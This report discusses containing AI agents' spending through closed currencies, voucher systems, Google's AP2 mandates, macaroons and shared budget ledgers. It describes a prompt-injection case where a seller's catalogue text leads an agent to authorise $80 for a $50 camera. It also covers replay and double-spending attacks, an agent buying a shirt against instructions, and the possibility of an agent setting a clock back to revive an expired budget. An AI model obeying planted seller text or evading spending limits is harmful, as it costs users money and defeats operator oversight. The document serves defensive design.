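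Feeding America, a network of about 200 American food banks, shows that moving prices can work in a closed currency (Prendergast, 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). Until 2005, headquarters offered donated truckloads of food to each food bank in turn, knowing little about what each one already had. Since then, the food banks have bid for the loads with an internal currency called shares. Food banks that serve more poor people receive more shares. A food bank with plenty of cereal can save its shares for food it lacks, and small food banks can borrow shares.

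The shares that food banks spend each day go back to all of them that night in proportion to need, so the currency cannot build up with whoever sells the most, as it could in the babysitting co-op. But Feeding America had an easier task than an operator of AI agents would, because its members are established charities that headquarters knows individually and that broadly share its aims.

### Hoarders, altruists and duplicates

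Kash and colleagues also consider hoarders, agents outside the basic model who value scrip for its own sake and keep working however much they have. Hoarding takes scrip out of circulation, so other agents run out more often unless more is issued. Hoarders also make a crash less likely, because somebody is always willing to work for scrip.

Altruists work even for agents who cannot pay, which has the same effect as adding money. A few of them make everyone else better off, but with enough of them nobody else has a reason to work. In one example, each agent can meet 1% of requests and loses a tenth as much by working as the requester gains. About 1,145 altruists are then enough to stop all other agents from volunteering, however large the system is. The designer should reduce the money supply to compensate. A language model trained to be helpful might well behave like an altruist, so a designer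 who set the supply assuming that all agents work only for pay could cause a crash.

Besides bringing extra grants, duplicate identities make an agent more likely to be chosen when it volunteers. Let R be an agent's chance of earning a dollar in a round divided by its chance of wanting to spend one. With a threshold of k dollars, the agent can pay for a share of its requests equal to (R − R^(k+1)) / (1 − R^(k+1)), or k/(k + 1) when R is 1. For a threshold of four dollars, that share is 48% when R is one half, 80% when R is 1, and 97% when R is 2. One duplicate roughly doubles R, but doubling it again takes two more, so each further duplicate helps less. Kash and colleagues conclude that a moderate charge for each new identity should deter most duplicates if the designer introduces it early. Once many agents have duplicates, those without them find little work and have a strong reason to create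 their own.

Duplicates can also cause a crash. A simulated system of 10,000 agents crashed when the average balance passed about $10.25. When a fifth of the agents had one duplicate each, the system crashed at $9.50, which was close to the best average balance without duplicates. A designer who mistook the duplicates for new agents and issued money for them would make the problem worse.

Agents that pool their money run out less often and so need to work less, which leaves more work for others. Kash and colleagues therefore regard collusion as mostly beneficial, apart from the risk of a crash. But collusion is a problem for an operator who has given each agent its own limit, because a pool lets one agent spend everyone's allowance. Even without collusion, an agent that earns circulating scrip and never spends it can end up with far more than its grant. The bound g·T does not apply to that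 agent unless tokens keep their original expiry dates when they change hands.

### What AI agents do with a closed currency

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 AI agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents earned wages, bought food and ran some of the 762 businesses, while a ledger tracked every rupee. In nine runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, 24 simulated hours after the start. After another 311 hours, they still had 96.7% of it. They had spent about 200 rupees (4% of the grant) more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

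The agents hardly used their power to set prices either. Regmi and colleagues compared runs with few tourist arrivals to runs with twelve times as many. Business revenue was 4.6 times higher in the busier runs, but wages were about the same and owners had changed only 0.3% of menu prices. Even if an operator allows prices to move, then, they may stay where they started, which would leave the system open to the kind of crash Kash and colleagues describe.

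Thirteen days is a short time to judge the effect of a windfall, and all the grant runs used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. In other runs, switching to gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured and cut median wealth by 23%. The agents in *EcoAgent-Bench* spent more when they had larger budgets. Issuers would therefore need to test for hoarding in the particular model and job.

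If an agent hoards, its voucher balance will rise to g·T and stay there, so an operator should plan for the full 2,400 tokens. For hoarding in a circulating system, Kash and colleagues propose adding money, which would leave the hoarders with even larger reserves. Expiry suits a containment system better because the operator can cancel idle tokens and issue the same number to agents that have run out, much as Feeding America returns spent shares to its members.

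In the other two experiments, agents need money to survive. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents built on five different models hired one another for jobs such as data analysis and document editing. The hiring agent had to pay at least half of the agreed price and could choose whether to pay the rest. Hiring agents underpaid for work of adequate quality 14% of the time. Even so, trade produced 1.58 times as much net value per completed task as having agents do all their own work, and it left wealth more evenly distributed. Every six rounds, the system removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. When replacement was six times as fast, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply.

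In *Diagon*, money enters circulation when agents receive an outside reward for each finished task and leaves when they pay for the computing they use, so the money supply follows the amount of useful work. If nobody bids for a task, its reward rises until somebody accepts, a compromise between fixed and moving prices. Liu and colleagues found that single-task contracts were not viable because the agents used too much computing to decide whom to hire and what to pay. The researchers therefore bundled ten tasks into each contract. Tokens for very small services could run into the same problem.

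In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) use money to decide which agent acts next. At each step of a task, the agents that consider themselves relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and whoever completes the task collects the reward. Money therefore goes to agents whose work was useful to the next one. Between tasks, every agent pays a fixed rent. The system deletes agents whose wealth falls below zero and creates variants of the richest.

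John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that a group of specialised agents improved from 15.9% to 57% on a set of maths problems, compared with 51.9% for a single agent built on the same model. The 57% comes from the best run. The average in Qi and colleagues' own results is 43.9%, below the single agent. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the average to 41.8%, cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling rewards lowered it to 40.9%. Too little money and too much both lowered the average, as Kash and colleagues' model would suggest, but the differences are small.

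Neither experiment tests containment, and their selection rules would be poorly suited to it. If a system deletes the poorest agents and copies the richest, agents that accumulate money will become more common, even if none of them intends to accumulate it. An operator who wants agents to hold few resources should judge them by their work and ignore their balances.

The rent in *Economy of Minds* discourages idleness, but it doesn't limit savings because it is a fixed charge. An agent that receives 600 tokens a week and pays 100 in rent can still add 500 to its balance every week. If the operator instead cancels 25% of the balance each week before issuing the next 600 tokens, the balance can approach 600/0.25, or 2,400, but never exceed it. Letting tokens expire after four weeks gives the same ceiling, but a whole batch then becomes worthless on a single date. The drawback of the percentage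 charge is that an agent saving for one large job would have about 1,640 tokens after four weeks, instead of the 2,400 it would have with four-week expiry.

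## Redeeming tokens: how a payment system checks what is being bought

Batch sizes and expiry dates limit how many tokens an agent can hold. To restrict the tokens to eligible goods, someone has to compare the actual purchase with the issuer's rule at redemption.

### One redemption from request to delivery

Suppose the agent in the week-long example wants ten hours of GPU time, which costs 20 compute tokens.

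1. The agent asks the GPU provider for ten hours. The provider replies with an order that lists the product, the quantity and the price.
2. The agent accepts the order and tells the provider to charge its tokens.
3. The provider sends the order to the operator's ledger. Software there checks that the agent has 20 unspent tokens, that they have not expired and that this provider may accept them.
4. The same software looks for the product on the list of eligible goods. If it finds a match, it marks the tokens as spent and sends an approval.
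5. The provider starts the machine and gives the agent access.
6. The provider bills the operator for $20. The operator compares the bill with the ledger and pays.

The operator can check the balance, the expiry date and the provider's identity against its own records. It cannot check the product in the same way, because the ledger receives only the provider's description. If the provider writes "GPU time, 10 hours" and delivers something else, the order still passes and the bill still matches. Only the provider and the agent see the goods, and the provider wants to make the sale, while the agent is the one whose purchases the operator is trying to restrict.

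Information can also be lost between the user's instruction and the companies that process the payment. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer records the order, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's provider records the instruction. All three records may be accurate, but the provider never passes on the instruction not to buy, so the retailer has no reason to refuse the order. Luitel proposes that the retailer check a signed version of the task's limits before it completes a sale. Scrip has such a check built in, since nobody can redeem a token without applying its rule, but the rule can cover only what the redemption system can check.

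### How finely a system can check purpose

The simplest rule restricts tokens to a named merchant. An operator could rely on this rule alone for the compute tokens, since only one provider accepts them. The agent could then spend them on anything that provider sells.

Card issuers can instead restrict the type of merchant. Every merchant that takes cards has a four-digit merchant category code for its main line of business, such as 5411 for grocery stores and supermarkets. The merchant's bank normally assigns the code, and a card issuer can decline payments to any merchant whose code it has not approved. Holders can therefore use shops that the issuer has never heard of. But the code doesn't show which goods the holder buys. The categories are also broad. No code covers GPU rental alone, so an operator who wanted to let AI agents rent GPUs would have to allow a broad class of computer or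 business services.

WIC, an American food programme, checks the products themselves. Each state keeps a list of approved foods by barcode. When a cashier scans an item, the till checks that the barcode is on the list and that the family has enough of that food left in its monthly allowance. This is much more precise, but every store needs suitable tills and somebody has to keep the list up to date.

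Another approach puts the conditions into digital money. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, published a technical design for "purpose-bound money" in 2023. The issuer wraps ordinary digital money in a program that sets conditions, such as which shops may accept it and until when. When a payment meets the conditions, the program releases the ordinary money to the shop, which can spend it on anything. This is the one-way exchange that an operator of AI agents wants. In one trial involving Amazon and the Singaporean company Grab, the program released a customer's payment only after the goods arrived.

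India's e-RUPI is simpler for the holder, who receives a prepaid voucher by phone, as a text message or QR code, and needs no bank card or payment app. The National Payments Corporation of India launched e-RUPI in 2021, and early vouchers paid for COVID-19 vaccinations at private hospitals. The hospital scans the voucher, the holder confirms with a code sent to the same phone, and the hospital receives the money.

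Each of these systems can make mistakes in both directions, as these hypothetical cases illustrate:

| What the system checks | A purchase that wrongly passes | A purchase that it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Named merchant | The GPU provider also sells web hosting, and the agent spends compute tokens on a website | The provider has no free GPUs, and the agent cannot rent an identical machine elsewhere |
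| Merchant category code | A shopper with a groceries-only card buys a gift card at a supermarket | A university rents out spare GPU time, but its code describes it as a college |
| Item list at the till | A cashier scans an approved cereal and hands over a different one | A manufacturer changes the box of an approved cereal, and the new barcode is not on the list yet |
| Purpose-bound money | A student uses a textbook voucher to buy headphones from an approved bookshop | The bookshop opens a new digital wallet that the program does not recognise |
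| e-RUPI | A hospital accepts a vaccination voucher but provides a different treatment | A clinic has the right vaccine but has not joined the scheme |

Writing the rule into the money ensures that the program applies it every time. The program can read a date or a wallet's address directly, but it relies on a courier, a customer or a shop to report whether a parcel has arrived or what was in it, and that report may be wrong.

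Finer rules let through fewer bad purchases, but they refuse more good ones. Those refusals matter more for an agent that works alone overnight than for a shopper who can ask the manager. The agent may stop work until the operator returns, or it may pay from its $100 of unrestricted money. If the operator responds by giving it more unrestricted money, the agent can spend more without any check on what it buys.

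### Stripe's payment tokens

Several companies now offer restricted ways for AI agents to pay, including the payments company Stripe, which has a shared payment token. The token is a credential for charging an ordinary card or bank account, so it is not scrip. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, it lets a seller charge a stored payment method without seeing the card number. Each token has a named seller, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry date, and the agent can revoke it at any time. An optional label can tie it to a particular shopping cart, but no setting restricts the type of goods.

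The agent's side also chooses the limits, and it normally sets the maximum to the price of the order. These limits protect the buyer from a seller that overcharges and make a stolen token less useful. They do little to restrict an agent that tries to buy the wrong thing, because that agent can request a token for it.

In Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, the customer limits what an agent buys by approving each request. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains that the agent first submits an amount, details of the seller and a description of at least 100 characters. If the customer approves the request within 30 minutes, Link gives the agent a credential that works for one purchase. If the price rises, the customer has to approve the new amount. The agent can list the individual items, but the list only changes what the customer sees on the approval screen. The agent also writes the description,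 so a customer who approves "GPU time for the experiment" is relying on the agent's account of the purchase.

Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and decide when an agent can act without further approval. If no person reads each request, the only way to restrict what the money is used for would be to restrict which sellers can receive it, as with the compute tokens.

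Blockchain payments have a similar gap. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that limit how much an agent can transfer and which functions it can use. More elaborate digital wallets can also apply rate limits and keep running totals. *SoK* still lists "misuse under valid authorization" as a main challenge, along with the weak link between a payment and the service it is meant to buy.

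### AP2 when the user is away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, comes closer to scrip because it can restrict the goods as well as the seller and the amount. It uses mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and on what terms. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. If the user will be away, each starts as an open mandate, which sets limits before anyone has chosen a product. A closed mandate authorises one particular order.

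Suppose the operator wants the agent to buy one licence for a speech dataset overnight, from any of the three approved vendors, for at most $120. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the order of events, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who has to check what. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the three vendors, the product IDs that count as the dataset, and a quantity of one. The payment mandate lists the same vendors as permitted payees, a maximum of $120 and a last date for payment.
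2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the operator. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved. The operator approves, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the operator's key or one that belongs to the agent's provider. Both mandates include an expiry time and identify the agent's own signing key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The operator leaves. The agent chooses a licence, and the vendor returns a signed order with the product and price.
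4. The agent fills in two closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the vendor's order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order. This prevents anyone from attaching the mandates to a different purchase.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet company. The credential provider checks the signatures, the payee, the amount and the date, and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
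6. The agent sends that credential and both checkout mandates to the vendor. The vendor checks that the hash matches its current order and that the vendor and the product are on the operator's lists.
7. The vendor's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order and takes the payment. The vendor and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Only the vendor compares the product with the operator's list. To protect the buyer's privacy, AP2 keeps the contents of the order out of the payment mandate. The payment companies see the payee, the amount and the hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what the agent is buying. So the vendor decides whether the goods are eligible, even though it profits from the sale. The signed records could expose a false decision in a later dispute. AP2 also allows a vendor to have another company do its checks, and an operator could insist on one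 that has no stake in the sale.

The protocol can do much of what the compute tokens do. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a budget limit for repeated payments. The verifier adds up past payments and refuses any new one that would bring the total above the budget. A payment mandate with a $600 budget and the GPU provider as its only payee would closely resemble 600 compute tokens. The item list is less flexible because, according to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, an agent cannot split one open checkout mandate across several orders. A mandate for 300 GPU-hours therefore could not cover thirty orders of ten hours each.

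The protocol treats unfamiliar limits more strictly than missing ones. A verifier that does not recognise a type of limit must treat that limit as failed, and the vendor can then ask the user to approve the order in person. But if the payment mandate has no list of payees, any payee passes.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads changes what it does, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They argue that the signed limits still keep the worst-case harm "strictly bounded". This is true of the amount of money, as long as the verifiers enforce the limits correctly. In the dataset example, even a thoroughly misled agent can spend no more than $120 on this order. But the agent drafts the limits, and it may have read text from a seller before doing so.

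### The August 2026 security analysis

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 of AP2 in August. They assumed that attackers could not forge signatures and looked for other ways attackers could cause harm. The five deployment designs they analyzed differ in whether the buyer and seller each use one agent or several, whether the agents call outside tools, whether both sides share those tools, and whether a marketplace stands between them.

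They found 48 threats and gave each one a score for every design in which it could occur. The score averages two numbers between 0 and 10. One is a standard measure of how severe a software weakness is, and the other adds up ten features of AI agents, such as autonomy and memory, that could make an attack worse. Aviv and colleagues multiply the average by 0.97 because they are rating demonstrations and not attacks that anyone has seen in real use. An attack that plants misleading text for the agent to read before it signs, for example, scores:

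(8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Eight of the 48 threats scored high (7.0 to 8.9) in at least one design. One person assigned the original scores. Eight outside experts then rated samples from a set of 25 threats, and their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. This shows that different people apply the method in much the same way, but not that the formula measures real danger.

Aviv and colleagues then carried out five demonstrations that together covered all eight high-rated threats. Four mainly concern identity and access. In one, a merchant obtained payment credentials belonging to a rival's customers because the issuer did not keep different merchants' records separate. In another, a fraudster with a stolen card falsely claimed that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check. The other two used a look-alike tool name and a look-alike web address.

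No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so Aviv and colleagues built their own testbed. Their demonstrations show that these attacks can work in a plausible system, but not how many real systems will have the same weaknesses.

### An $80 authorization for a $50 camera

The remaining demonstration is directly relevant to purpose restrictions. A user asks for one camera at no more than $50 and then leaves the agent to buy it. The agent consists of several smaller agents. One of them compares the draft mandates with the user's request and is supposed to raise an alarm if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing.

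Three things then go wrong. A software update has changed the checking agent's instructions, so it now accepts a departure from the request if circumstances seem to justify it. The seller's catalogue contains such a justification, a statement that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will become clear at checkout. The seller's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee, and the agent's software copies this into the draft payment mandate.

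The trusted surface shows the user that the maximum is $80 and that any payee is allowed, but presents both as room for costs at checkout. The checking agent has not warned the user, who approves. The seller later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

The seller's text was not enough by itself. Aviv and colleagues describe the attack as a series of steps that fails if any one is missing, and it also needed a user to approve the higher figure. But the seller did not have to break into any system to supply the misleading text, because sellers write their own catalogues.

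Their proposed remedies address each link:

- The developer keeps a record of every change to the checking agent's instructions. Ordinary software, outside the language model, applies the rule about when to raise an alarm.
- The agent's software keeps track of where each piece of text came from. A seller's text can report a price or a fee, but it can never justify a higher limit or remove a restriction.
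- The trusted surface shows the exact maximum and states plainly when there is no restriction on the payee. It rejects a maximum above the user's limit, and a missing payee restriction that the user has not explicitly accepted.

The last remedy works only if the trusted surface gets the $50 limit from the user. If it relies on the agent to report the limit, a misled agent can report $80. Detecting the problem afterwards is also difficult. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner to look for AP2 weaknesses, but it missed the planted-text threat every time in their tests on a design with several agents on each side.

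Scrip has an advantage here. In the week-long example, the operator decides what each token can buy before the agent reads anything from a seller, and nothing in a catalogue can increase the 300 data tokens to 480. The advantage disappears if the operator lets the agent propose additions to the list of eligible goods and approves them without much thought, as the user did with the camera.

### A dataset licence with computing time inside

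In the camera case, the verifiers correctly found that the purchase fitted the written rule, but the rule no longer matched what the user wanted. A rule that matches exactly what the operator intended can also fail if the product's label is misleading or incomplete. The vendor's signature cannot reveal this, because it proves only that nobody has altered the order since the vendor signed it.

Suppose one of the three data vendors sells a "speech dataset, research licence" for $100. The licence is worth $30, and the other $70 pays for credit on the vendor's own GPUs, enough for 35 hours at $2 an hour. An agent that spends its 300 data tokens on three such packages gets 105 GPU-hours, in addition to the 300 hours that its compute tokens buy, for a total of 405. If vendors put nearly the whole price into computing, the total would approach 450 hours, which is what all 900 tokens would buy if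 the operator had not divided them into two kinds.

The operator's ledger would approve these purchases because the vendor and the product are both on its lists. A merchant category code would not stop them, and neither would a Stripe token limited to this vendor and a price of $100. AP2 requires every item in the order to match an entry on the operator's list, so the vendor's check should fail if the computing credit appears on a separate line. The order passes if the vendor sells the whole package at the same price under the approved product ID.

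All of this can happen without a dishonest vendor or a scheming agent. The vendor may advertise the package openly, and the agent may choose it because the extra computing helps with the experiment.

The operator could agree with each vendor exactly what a product ID includes, and treat any change as a new product that needs approval. It could also set a price limit for each product. If the licence normally costs $30, a limit of $35 would block the $100 package. More directly, the operator could have the vendor send the files to the operator's own storage and give the agent access there. The agent would then have the data but no vendor account, and so none of the computing credit or other permissions that come with one.

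These measures would sometimes block a legitimate purchase. Vendors that hold sensitive data, such as medical records, may let researchers analyse it only on the vendor's own machines, so a licence without computing time would be useless. The operator could allow the package but charge 30 data tokens for the licence and 70 compute tokens for the GPU credit. The agent's total computing time would stay at 300 GPU-hours if the vendor divides the price honestly.

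## Counterfeiting, copying and double spending

Precise rules about eligible goods achieve little if the agent can make its own tokens. Every check at redemption assumes that the tokens are genuine, that they carry the limits the operator set, and that nobody has spent them before. Four kinds of failure would break those assumptions:

| Failure | In the week-long example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
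| Minting without authority | The agent creates 600 extra compute tokens | Only the operator controls the key or program that creates tokens |
| Altering a token's limits | The agent changes "data" to "compute" or moves an expiry date | A signature that stops matching after any change |
| Copying a token | A stranger finds a token in a log file and spends it | A token that works only with its holder's key |
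| Double spending | The agent pays two vendors with the same 20 tokens | A single-use identifier, and a ledger that checks and debits in one step |

The ceiling M + rS holds only if S is the amount the operator issued. If the agent could sell each of its 900 tokens twice at a resale rate of 0.6, its ceiling would rise from $640 to $1,180.

### Signatures, serial numbers and the ledger

A digital signature is a code that the operator computes from a message with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it. Suppose the operator signs the statement "20 data tokens, three named vendors, expires Friday". As long as the private key stays secret, the agent cannot alter this statement or mint tokens by writing a new one, because the result would fail the check.

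Signatures do not prevent copying, because a copy of a signed message has an equally valid signature. If the operator issued the 300 data tokens as signed files, and each vendor checked only the signature and its own records, the agent could send the same files to all three vendors and get $900 worth of licences. To prevent this, each token needs a unique serial number, and the vendors need a shared record of the numbers already spent.

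Once vendors have to check a shared ledger, the operator may as well keep the whole balance there. The agent then holds only a credential for requesting payments, and editing its own copy of the balance changes nothing. One drawback is that nobody can redeem tokens while the ledger is offline. The ledger also records every purchase, so people who want privacy may prefer bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can spend. An operator trying to contain an agent, however, usually wants that record.

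Bearer tokens also need some central check. In Tallon's design in *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment*, the recipient of a coin exchanges it at the mint for a new one. The exchange voids the old coin and any copy the payer kept.

A thief could also copy a token before its holder spends it. The usual defence is to name the holder's public key in the token and require a signature from the matching private key with every payment, which a stranger who finds the token in a log cannot produce. The signature has to cover the payee, the amount and a single-use identifier. Otherwise, the thief could copy a signature along with the token and use both again. These checks don't stop the agent from signing a payment on a stranger's behalf.

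### The mint and the purse

Inside a single computer system, the structure of the program can protect the tokens. Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000), in *Capability-based Financial Instruments*, proposed a design that programmers still use as a standard example. It relies on object capabilities, in which a program can use an object, such as an account, only if it holds a reference to that object, and it cannot invent references.

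A mint creates purses with any starting balance. A purse can report its balance, create another empty purse and accept a deposit from a purse of the same currency. Each deposit moves an amount from one purse to the other, so the total stays the same.

*The Need for Capability Policies* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) lists six rules that the design should satisfy. One is that only someone who has the mint can change the total amount of its currency. Another is that a mint can inflate only its own currency, so an operator with separate mints for compute and data tokens would not lose control of computing time if the data mint leaked. Others include that balances can't go negative and that no one can change the balance of a purse they don't have.

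A purse also needs a way to detect counterfeits. In the version that Drossopoulou and Noble reproduce, the mint has a matching sealer and unsealer. The sealer locks something in a box that only the unsealer can open. Each purse has a private function that reduces its balance, and it shares this function only in a sealed box. The receiving purse opens the box, runs the function and adds the same amount to its own balance. A counterfeit purse has no access to the sealer, so the deposit fails. The function accepts only amounts between zero and the purse's balance. Without that limit, a "deposit" of −50 tokens would move 50 tokens from the recipient to the payer.

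Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh adapted the design for payments between computers in *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*. If the agent used it to pay the GPU provider 20 tokens, with the operator as the bank, the payment would go like this:

1. The agent creates an empty purse at the bank and moves 20 tokens into it from its main purse.
2. It sends the provider a reference to the new purse along with its order.
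3. The provider cannot tell whether the reference leads to a real purse, and the agent may still be able to empty it. The provider therefore asks the bank to move 20 tokens from it into the provider's own purse.
4. The bank looks for the agent's purse in its table for that currency. If the purse is missing or has too little in it, the deposit fails. Otherwise the bank changes both balances.
5. The provider starts the machine only after the bank confirms the deposit.

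The agent can send the same reference to ten providers, but only one of them can collect the 20 tokens, because the deposit gives that provider exclusive possession. Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh point out that sharing is easy for computers and exclusive possession is hard, while the reverse is true of physical goods.

The design depends on denying everyone else access to the mint. The Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint*, a working version, gives the mint only one function, which creates a purse with a chosen balance. Drossopoulou and Noble warn that even a harmless-looking addition, such as a function that reports which mint a purse came from, could give untrusted code access to the mint itself. Payments over a network cannot rely on unforgeable references, so Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh use web addresses that are too long to guess. This is a weaker protection because anyone who sees such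 an address can use it.

### Passing on a narrower permission

An agent that hires sub-agents has to pass on some of its spending power. It can attenuate that power, which means adding limits that the recipient cannot remove. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes an efficient way to do this with a type of web credential.

The method uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code. The operator starts with a secret root key and an identifier for the grant:

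sig₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

Each new restriction produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sigₙ = HMAC(sigₙ₋₁, restrictionₙ)

A macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest signature. Suppose the operator adds the restriction "GPU time only" and gives the agent a macaroon that ends in sig₁. The agent can add "expires Friday", compute sig₂ and pass the result to a sub-agent without contacting the operator. If the sub-agent deletes "expires Friday", the shorter list is valid only with sig₁, which the sub-agent cannot compute from sig₂. It can add "expires Sunday", but the Friday limit still applies because a request must satisfy every restriction. When the sub-agent makes a request, the operator recomputes the chain from the root key and checks that the last signature matches the one in the macaroon.

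A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, for instance that nobody has revoked the grant. López-Alt (2013) formally defines security for such schemes in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, so the three data vendors would have to either ask the operator to check each one or hold a key that would let any of them create tokens. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem but is slower to compute.

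### Ten sub-agents with 600 tokens each

A macaroon can limit what each sub-agent does, but it does not track their combined spending. Suppose an agent has 600 compute tokens and gives each of ten sub-agents a macaroon limiting it to 600 tokens. No sub-agent has a looser limit than the agent, so every signature and restriction is valid. But if the system counts each sub-agent's spending separately, together they can spend 6,000 tokens, enough for 3,000 GPU-hours instead of 300. Lowering each limit to 300 tokens would still let them spend 3,000.

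A restriction such as "GPU time only" applies to each request separately, while a budget depends on all the requests made so far. *Scarce Objects* argues that programs that interact across a trust boundary need conservation as well as access rules, meaning they need to treat a resource as something that runs out.

One solution is to split the budget. The agent gives each sub-agent 60 tokens and gives up its claim to them. Total spending cannot exceed 600 tokens, but a sub-agent that needs 90 has to stop even if another has 60 to spare.

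The alternative is to charge every payment to the sub-agent and to everyone above it. If bₐ is the amount that agent a has left, a payment of x goes through only if:

x ≤ bₐ for the payer and every agent above it

The ledger then subtracts x from all of those balances. Suppose each of the ten sub-agents has a limit of 600. If one spends 250 tokens and another spends 200, the parent has 150 left. A third sub-agent that asks for 200 gets nothing, although its own limit is still 600. Total spending stays within 600 regardless of how many sub-agents or levels of delegation there are.

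This makes each sub-agent's limit a ceiling, not a reservation. OpenZeppelin's *Allowance API Reference*, which documents software for delegated spending on a blockchain, makes the same distinction. Allowances in that software can add up to more than the pool, and who gets the money depends on the order of transactions. Ceilings allow more flexible use of the whole budget, but one sub-agent that spends heavily can leave the others with nothing.

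### CIcash

CIcash, an open-source library released in 2026, combines several of these defences. An operator gives an agent a budget with an expiry date, a maximum payment, and lists of permitted payees and purposes. The agent can pass on a narrower version through the same chain of HMAC signatures, and each payment reduces the balance of every agent above the payer. The operator can revoke an agent's budget and everything delegated from it at once.

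A copied token is useless by itself because each payment also needs a proof that is made with the holder's secret and applies only to that request. The amount and the payee come from a quote that the merchant has signed, so a misleading web page cannot cause the agent to enter a different account. If the agent repeats a request with the same identifier, the ledger charges only once, even if the system restarts between the two attempts. One test ran 160 payments in 16 parallel threads against a single cap, and the total stopped exactly at the cap.

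The purpose restriction is weaker than the cap because the merchant names the purpose in its quote. The library, like other payment systems, therefore has difficulty verifying what the agent is really buying.

CIcash's documentation also lists several gaps. No network of merchants accepts the tokens, and nothing converts them into real money, so for now the library is mainly useful for limiting calls to services that the operator already pays for. The ledger records every payment, with no privacy protection. Buyers cannot dispute a purchase. Expiry dates and rate limits depend on the computer's clock, so an agent that can set the clock back could revive an expired budget. No outside party has audited the code.

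### Payments at the same moment

CIcash's test with 16 threads guards against double spending that can happen even when every token is genuine. Two sub-agents can both check a shared balance, find enough in it, and pay before either payment reaches the ledger.

Khan found this pattern among the public reports behind *Token Budgets*. The search covered 21 software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, each with at least 1,000 stars from users, and used terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, Khan kept 110: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for missing budget features and five borderline cases. Eleven of the 110 involved delegation to several agents. A second person independently classified the reports using a slightly different four-category scheme and agreed with the original classification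 89% of the time.

Khan chose the projects partly because they had budget features or reports of overspending, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. It also leaves out closed commercial products and problems nobody reported publicly. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 other projects chosen by popularity and found similar reports in 12 of them.

Khan then reproduced the delegation problem with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, at a cost of 23 units. In the uncoordinated version, the program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 runs, each of the three checks showed the full 60 units, so all three calls went ahead and spent a total of 69.

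In the corrected version, each sub-agent had to reserve an estimated 31 units before its call, and a lock allowed only one sub-agent at a time to change the balance. Two reservations would have totalled 62 units, so only one sub-agent could proceed. The program never exceeded the budget in 30 runs, but it reserved more than necessary, since two calls would have used only 46 units. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs show how the error works but are weak evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

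Khan's own tool prevents the error earlier. It is written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it. The tool did no better than the properly locked counter at staying within the budget, but its advantage is that a programmer cannot forget the lock. It does not protect against an agent that can run code outside the tool.

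### Replays and retries

Signed mandates can also be spent twice. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on AP2 in which an attacker resubmitted a valid mandate or redirected it to another merchant or task. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks.

Lan and colleagues at eBay added two checks. A context check compares the agent, merchant, task and permitted action with those in the mandate. A nonce, a number that the verifier accepts only once, prevents reuse. The nonce alone stopped repeated submissions but not redirected mandates, and the context check alone did the opposite. With both checks, the verifier stopped every attack in the simulation and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

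The perfect score is unsurprising because each check exactly matches an attack in the test. The zero probably overstates how weak a full AP2 deployment is, because version 0.2 has the vendor compare the mandate with a hash of its own order, which should catch some redirected mandates. Lan and colleagues note that their verifier cannot help when someone tricks a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

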